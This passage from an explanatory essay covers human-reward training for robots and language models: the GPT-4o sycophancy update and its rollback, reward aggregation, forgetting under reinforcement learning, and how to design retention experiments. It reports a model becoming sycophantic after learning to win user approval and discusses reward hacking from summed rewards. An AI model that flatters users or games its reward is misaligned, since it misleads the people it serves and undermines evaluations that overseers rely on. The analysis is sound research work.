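|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

A modest weight on user ratings doesn't change which reply scores highest, but a larger one reverses the order. These numbers are only illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its real weights or scores.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. No evaluation that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

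The user trial was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to earn approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval. Cobot's measures of success had the same weakness.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The new prompt reduced much of the harm before OpenAI restored the previous version, a process that began on Monday and took about 24 hours. A cue can thus change a model's behaviour within hours without new training, though this one was only a stopgap.

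The rewards came partly from ordinary people, on a far larger scale than in any other case. They rated single replies, and the model's manner changed in conversations about their fears, anger and plans. The episode is a weak experiment because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no measurement of sycophancy or test of each change by itself. The ratings probably contributed to the change in manner, but how much is unknown.

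OpenAI's proposed remedies included giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, testing for sycophancy before launch and offering a choice of default personalities. The company conceded that one default could not suit so many people. Cobot avoided this problem by keeping a separate learner for each user. A choice of personalities would be a simpler way for ChatGPT to vary its behaviour between users, with each user's selection as the cue for which behaviour to produce.

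### What a sum conceals

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so we can't tell from it what summing rewards does by itself. Two papers from 2026 examine summing directly. Summing hid the disagreement between the toy robot's two trainers, and *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loss of information in language models. It considers GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several replies to one prompt and compares each reply's reward with the others' rewards.

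Suppose one reply is correct but badly formatted and another is wrong but neatly formatted. If correctness and format each count for half the score, both replies score 0.5. In a group of only such replies, every score equals the average, so training doesn't favour the correct ones. The paper's example rewards are correctness, format and length, which software can usually check. Its analysis therefore applies to any summed reward and doesn't test human trainers.

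*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) lists three further problems. The first is scale, which Shelton had already raised as an objection to adding different people's rewards. The scores may also be calibrated differently, so that a 0.8 for safety doesn't mean the same as a 0.8 for helpfulness. Finally, an update that improves one score may lower another. The paper proposes combining policies instead of rewards, as Cobot did to serve several people in one room. The paper's reward functions stand for human preferences such as helpfulness and safety, so any human judgement reaches the learner only through a function.

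### Does learning a new task erase old ones?

Conflict between rewards that are added together is a separate problem from whether a model can retain several behaviours at once. The main experiments on retention compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. These experiments mostly use automatic rewards.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. The only reward was an automatic check of whether the answer was right. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on unrelated tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss on these tests, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar levels only with substantial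 forgetting. A robot model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when the researchers tested it on opening and closing drawers.

Their explanation rests on how far the model moves from its starting point. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

KL = Σ π₀(y) × ln(π₀(y) / π(y))

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the trained model's. The researchers average this over prompts from the new task. A value of zero means that the probabilities have not changed.

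Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After rewards for any correct answer | 74.25% | 24.75% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After imitation of examples that all say B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but imitation changed the model much more than reward did. Reward strengthens the correct answers a model already tends to give, while imitation trains it to follow the examples, even ones it was unlikely to produce.

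A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small experiment with images of digits and clothes, and 71% in the language models. In the small experiment, the change in the network's weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure.

To test the explanation directly, the researchers also calculated which set of correct labels would change the model least in the small experiment, and used those labels for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, on science questions, a method that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained old skills about as well as one that also used its wrong answers. The source of the answers therefore mattered more than whether the learner received negative rewards. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise credits reinforcement learning's advantage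 mainly to training on the model's own outputs.

Trainers who give human reward also respond to the learner's own actions, so this account suggests that their training should erase relatively little of what the learner already knew. The account is incomplete, though, because the TurtleBot's version of TAMER also learned from its own actions and still forgot.

Later work disputes how much of the difference in forgetting comes from the training method. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning often causes forgetting because researchers choose settings that maximise the new skill. In one test of tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more of the old abilities. When a model learned science and then tool use, gentler settings for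 the second task let it keep the first skill. In one experimental setup from *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning need not cause severe forgetting. It doesn't fully overturn Shenfeld and colleagues' result, because Shenfeld's team had also tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs. Joshi and colleagues used larger models, and their main comparison was with a form of self-imitation without reward. Their finding still poses a problem for someone who teaches several behaviours with fixed settings, because the settings that teach the new behaviour best may also damage an old one.

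In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that reinforcement learning generally protects old skills. They trained models that handle both images and text on five recent tasks in sequence, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. With standard reinforcement learning, the models forgot earlier tasks. Software can check the answers, which were choices, numbers or directions, so these rewards did not come from people either.

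Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the new task is the wrong thing to limit, because forgetting means that behaviour on the old task has changed. They prove that the average reward on an old task can change by at most

B × √(H × D / 2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in a reply, and D is the average KL per token on the old task's prompts. If rewards run from 0 to 1, replies have at most 200 tokens and D is 0.0001, the old task can lose no more than 0.1. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the two tasks are similar. A dog's behaviour after "beg" may change a little while its behaviour after "sit" changes a lot.

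Other results also weaken the link between new-task KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) added new knowledge to models and found that a larger KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation used only six data points, and the comparison covered training by imitation, not by reward. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the internal circuits of a three-billion-parameter model after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind old abilities, but the model also learned the new task more slowly.

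The slower learning matters because a method can appear to retain everything when it has learned little. A robot study suggests that the starting model also matters. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large pretrained robot models learned tasks one after another by reinforcement learning. The forgetting returned when any one of three things was removed: the pretrained model, training on the model's own actions, or a technique that updates only a small set of added weights.

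Rehearsal, which helped the sandwich-making robot keep its first task, also helps language models keep old skills. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a tiny model to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition with three-digit numbers, one task after another, and found that rehearsing old examples reduced forgetting. In tests with ordinary language, rehearsing examples the model had generated itself also worked. This training used no reward, but human trainers can use rehearsal too if they keep their past judgements, as Bai and colleagues did in their regular retraining.

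## What evidence the claim needs, and how the cases measure up

It takes less evidence to show that something can happen than to show that it usually does. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish demonstrations of what a system can do from scientific studies, which test a hypothesis and control for other explanations. The 2013 claim mostly needs a demonstration, because one person teaching one robot several behaviours is enough to show that it is possible. But the claim is also that human reward alone caused the behaviours, so an experiment has to rule out changes to the algorithm and any other influence that could have produced the behaviours without the trainer's judgement.

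### Settings fixed before the first lesson

Adjusting the settings after a failed lesson, even slightly, changes the algorithm. The safe procedure is to choose the settings, inputs and actions before the first lesson and, if any of them has to change, to reteach every behaviour with the new version. On Nexi, that would have meant teaching "go to" a second time.

Experiments with programmed rewards show that tuning an algorithm separately for each task can make it look more reliable than it is with one setting for all of them. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms on six small simulated tasks. DeepQ, a neural-network learner, appeared reliable when they tuned each algorithm separately for each task. With the single setting that had the best average score across all six tasks, it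 did worse than random actions on two of them.

Tuning on the first behaviour alone is also risky. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) tuned learners during a small part of their lifetime and then froze the settings. One simulated four-legged robot had to walk for the first half of the experiment and run for the second. They tuned it on walking for 1% of the experiment's length. It walked better early on than a robot with standard settings, but later learned almost nothing about running. In another test, the rewards for certain objects alternated between −1 and +2, much as the toy robot's two trainers reward opposite actions. A learner tuned for a fifth of its lifetime started well but did worse overall.

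Designers would therefore do better to choose the settings on several practice behaviours that are not part of the test.

### Conflicting behaviours and controls

The behaviours must require different actions in the same states, or a single policy could satisfy them all. If two behaviours require the same action in 90% of the test positions, a robot that has learned only the first will score 90% on the second. "Go to" and "keep conversational distance" overlap in this way, so a test of those two should concentrate on the last two feet of the approach.

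A control without feedback shows how an untrained learner scores. Patterson and colleagues' 2023 guide recommends comparisons with very simple policies, such as random actions. A reviewer once pointed out that a program for the card game hearts might look good only because nobody had tried a random player. An untrained Nexi picks one of four actions and repeats it, so it would stay still in a quarter of trials. Each of Knox's successful sessions ended with the object where Nexi should stay still, so a quarter of untrained robots would also have passed that check.

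In a second control, the software replays the button presses from a real session at their original times but shuffles which are +1 and which are −1, so the rewards carry no information about the robot's actions. If the robot still learns the behaviour, the trainer's judgement can't be the reason. The control keeps the original times because the amount of feedback can affect learning. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) used a programmed teacher to correct simulated robot arms and found that the best amount of feedback changed as the arms improved.

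The Nexi experiment had no control without feedback, but this only slightly weakens its evidence. TAMER's predictions all stay at zero until someone presses a button, so moving the object could not have taught the robot anything by itself.

Experimenters should also list the trainer's other influences and remove those they can. Besides moving objects and using lures, the trainers of Nexi and the TurtleBot could pause learning, which let them choose which experience the robot learned from. They also decided when to end a session. A trainer who stops as soon as the robot seems to behave correctly may catch it at a lucky moment, and a fixed session length prevents this. Inputs designed for a particular task are harder to remove. Arumugam and colleagues removed them by having Deep COACH learn from raw images, but this required adding several components to COACH.

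### Trainers, scorers and failed attempts

Inventors know how to get the best out of their own algorithms, a bias that Patterson and colleagues call the "designer's curse". The problem is worse with human reward because an inventor who does the training also supplies the learning signal. Other people have to teach the behaviours before anyone can claim that the method works for people in general.

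A programmed trainer avoids the inventor's bias but doesn't show that a person can teach the behaviour. Harnack and colleagues point out that people's feedback varies in accuracy, delay and consistency, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one change. A program can give two algorithms exactly the same kind of feedback, so it is useful for choosing settings and comparing methods.

The experimenters should define success before training starts, and someone other than the trainer should judge it. Otherwise the trainer can decide afterwards that the robot has done what was wanted. For example, a robot that swings from side to side because its feedback was contradictory would look much like one that had learned "toy tantrum". A better test than the trainer's own judgement is to show recordings to someone who doesn't know what the trainer was teaching and ask which behaviour each one shows.

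The evidence has to include every attempt, even the failures. In a case study, Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce a well-known result with simulated robots. Their 30 runs varied more than the original five had. When they kept only the best five, their results came much closer to the published ones. This doesn't show that the original researchers selected runs, but it does show how much selection can improve a result. For Nexi, the videos show three failures alongside the five successes, so the success rate for the day was at most five in eight.

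### What five successes can show

Suppose a method succeeds with probability p in each independent trial. It then succeeds in all n trials with probability pⁿ. When every trial succeeds, the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is the value of p at which this probability is 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Result | Lower end of the interval |
|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 0.025 |
| 4 in 4 | 0.40 |
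| 5 in 5 | 0.48 |
| 10 in 10 | 0.69 |
| 36 in 36 | 0.90 |

Five successes in five trials are therefore compatible with a method that fails about half the time.

Knox's five successes don't support even the lower bound of 0.48. The count leaves out the failures, and the sessions were not independent, because one person taught them all and improved with practice. For estimating the share of people who could teach Nexi, the sample is one trainer, and the lower bound is 0.025.

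More runs also help expose rare failures. In one simulated task, about 5% of a standard learner's runs went very badly. Ten runs would include no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for a strong claim and that even 30 can be too few.

Comparing algorithms takes even more runs. Patterson and colleagues (2024) ran each of their four algorithms 250 times at every setting, and simulated 10,000 papers that used fewer runs. With three runs per setting, between 7% and 54% of the simulated papers ranked the algorithms wrongly, depending on the task. With 30 runs the error rate still reached 22% on one task, and with 100 it was at most 1%. MacGlashan and colleagues gave no number of runs for their TurtleBot comparison of COACH and TAMER, so it is weak evidence about which method is generally better.

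### Retesting earlier behaviours

To show joint retention, experimenters also have to retest every earlier behaviour after each new lesson, with learning switched off so that the trainer can't repair an old behaviour during the test. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) records the scores in a matrix, with one row for the results after each lesson. In this invented example, a robot learns three behaviours in turn, and its score is the share of test positions in which it chooses the right action.

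| Tested after | Go to | Look away | Magnetic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lesson 1: go to | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Lesson 2: look away | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Lesson 3: magnetic control | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Average backward transfer measures how later lessons changed earlier behaviours. If R(i, j) is the score on behaviour j after lesson i, and T is the number of lessons, then

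average backward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

where the sum covers every behaviour except the last. "Go to" fell from 0.90 to 0.50 and "look away" from 0.85 to 0.70, so the result is

½ × [(0.50 − 0.90) + (0.70 − 0.85)] = −0.275

A negative value means the learner forgot earlier behaviours, and a positive one means later lessons improved them. The average can hide large differences. Here, "go to" lost more than twice as much as "look away".

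The matrix also gives forward transfer, the effect of earlier lessons on a behaviour the learner hasn't yet been taught. Just before their own lessons, "look away" and "magnetic control" both scored 0.20, compared with 0.25 for an untrained robot, so average forward transfer is −0.05. Conflicting behaviours can easily make this negative, because the robot starts the new lesson with the wrong habits.

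Backward transfer can look good when a learner has learned little, because it then has little to forget. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks to recognise handwritten digits in 20 tasks, with the digits rotated by a different angle in each. Using a separate small network for each task prevented forgetting, but accuracy averaged only 56%. Their method stores old examples and avoids changes that would increase errors on them. It reached 86% accuracy with a backward transfer of +0.05. Experimenters should therefore report final scores alongside backward transfer.

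Training longer on each task can make forgetting worse. An ordinary network's backward transfer was −0.08 when it saw each task's examples once and −0.40 when it saw them five times. So a trainer who perfects the newest behaviour may be damaging the older ones.

### How the cases compare

No case meets all of these standards.

| Case | Reading of the claim tested | Trainers | Behaviours | What was fixed | Controls | Retention test |
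|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexi | Separate training | Knox, co-inventor of TAMER | Five | Inputs; action timing may have changed after the first behaviour | None reported | None |
| TurtleBot | Separate training, and retention of two lessons within one behaviour | One co-author | Five | Settings, inputs and actions | TAMER for comparison; none without feedback or with shuffled feedback | Informal: the ball lesson after the cylinder lesson |
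| Terence | One learner with several tricks | The trainer in a video | Three shown | Learning rules; the program added its own inputs and actions | None shown | None |
| Cobot | Separate learners for different people | 254 users | Individual preferences, clearest for two users | Update rule, actions and kinds of input | Behaviour with a user present, compared with the whole period | None |
| Simulated robots and games taught by comparisons | Separate training | Researchers for new behaviours; contractors for most standard robot tasks | Backflips, opposite spins and others | Settings, apparently, for each robot or game | Programmed feedback and true reward, on standard tasks | None |
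| Robot arm with separate criteria | One policy with several variations | People who compared recordings | Three target bowls, two pegs and others | One policy within each task | A single overall preference | None; it learned all variations together |
| Anthropic's assistant | One policy trained on pooled feedback | Crowdworkers | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Training method | An assistant trained only for helpfulness | Programming, which it had learned by imitation |

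The TurtleBot experiment gives the strongest evidence that the algorithm stayed unchanged, and Cobot and the assistant give the strongest evidence of teaching by outside trainers. None of the cases shows people teaching several behaviours one after another by reward alone, with every earlier behaviour retested after each new one.

### Was the 2013 demonstration the first?

The 2013 paper's abstract claims more than its introduction, which limits the claim to robots and TAMER. In the conclusion, Knox and colleagues call their work the first "focused" demonstration with several robotic behaviours. They also discuss two earlier projects in which robots learned from human reward. In one, the robot also learned from demonstrations and programmed reward. In the other, the trainer followed a fixed rule, rewarding every desired action and punishing all others. Knox and colleagues therefore claim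 to be first only with "free-form" reward, where the trainer decides how to respond.

Cobot, which the paper credits, weakens the abstract's broad wording. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call it one of the first systems to involve a person in a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Their survey is less reliable on Nexi, because it describes the robot's feedback as action advice and its algorithm as SARSA(λ), while the 2013 paper describes numerical rewards and a nearest-neighbours model.

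The 2013 paper's 22 references include one on Cobot but omit the 2002 paper on Terence, the 2002 work on clicker training for AIBO, and the 1997 paper on a mobile robot that learned several tasks from well-timed rewards. Whether or not Knox and colleagues knew of this work, their paper never explains how its claim differs from these cases.

Terence is an animated character, and its trainer also used a lure, so it isn't a counterexample to a claim about robots taught only by reward. The 1997 robot comes closer, although it started from one innate sequence of actions rather than separate movements. The strongest claim Knox and colleagues can make is that they taught a physical robot several behaviours from basic movements, using only free-form human reward and one set of inputs and actions.

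### An experiment on joint retention

A simulated Nexi would suit a test of joint retention, because many people could train it online and software could copy the learner at any moment. The robot would have Nexi's four actions and two inputs, plus a third input for the colour of a lamp. Each colour would signal one of three behaviours: "go to", "look away" and "magnetic control". The learner would be a neural network like Deep COACH's, in which the behaviours share weights, because a learner with a separate memory for each colour would pass the test by design. It could replay old feedback, as Deep COACH does, provided the replay worked the same way from the first lesson.

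Before recruiting anyone, the experimenters would test different settings with a programmed trainer that responds late and makes mistakes. They would use two practice behaviours, "keep conversational distance" and "toy tantrum", and choose the settings with the best average score. They would then publish those settings and the pass mark.

Thirty-six people who had no part in the design would each teach all three behaviours to one robot. Six people would follow each of the six possible orders, so that practice and tiredness would not always affect the same behaviour. Every lesson would last ten minutes, and the object would follow the same prearranged schedule each time. The trainers' only controls would be two buttons.

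After each lesson, the software would switch learning off and test all three behaviours by changing the lamp's colour. It would use 60 positions where each behaviour requires a different action, such as with the object two feet straight ahead. Someone who could not see the lamp would watch recordings and name the behaviour in each.

A robot would pass if it scored at least 80% on every behaviour at the end, and if its score on each of the first two had fallen by no more than 10 percentage points since that behaviour was taught. A robot whose trainer gave up would count as a failure. If all 36 robots passed, the confidence interval for the pass rate would have a lower bound of 90%.

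Four comparisons would help to explain the result:

- **A constant lamp.** Another 36 people would train robots whose lamp never changed colour. Without a cue, a robot can be right for only one of the three behaviours in each test position, so its average score can't exceed one-third. A higher score would mean that the robot had found another cue.
- **A copy without the second lesson.** After the first lesson, the software would copy each robot and let the copy practise for ten minutes without new feedback. If the copy's score on the first behaviour fell by 0.05 and the original's fell by 0.25, the second lesson would account for a loss of 0.20. This matters because Deep COACH sometimes forgot even while learning a single behaviour.
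- **Shuffled feedback.** New robots would receive the recorded presses at their original times, with the positive and negative signs shuffled within each minute.
- **No feedback.** Untrained robots would take the same tests.

If the robots with a changing lamp still forgot earlier behaviours, comparing the six teaching orders would help to find the cause. For example, if they retained "go to" after being taught "magnetic control" but lost it after being taught "look away", the experimenters could look for interference between "go to" and "look away" instead of concluding that the learner can't retain more than one behaviour.
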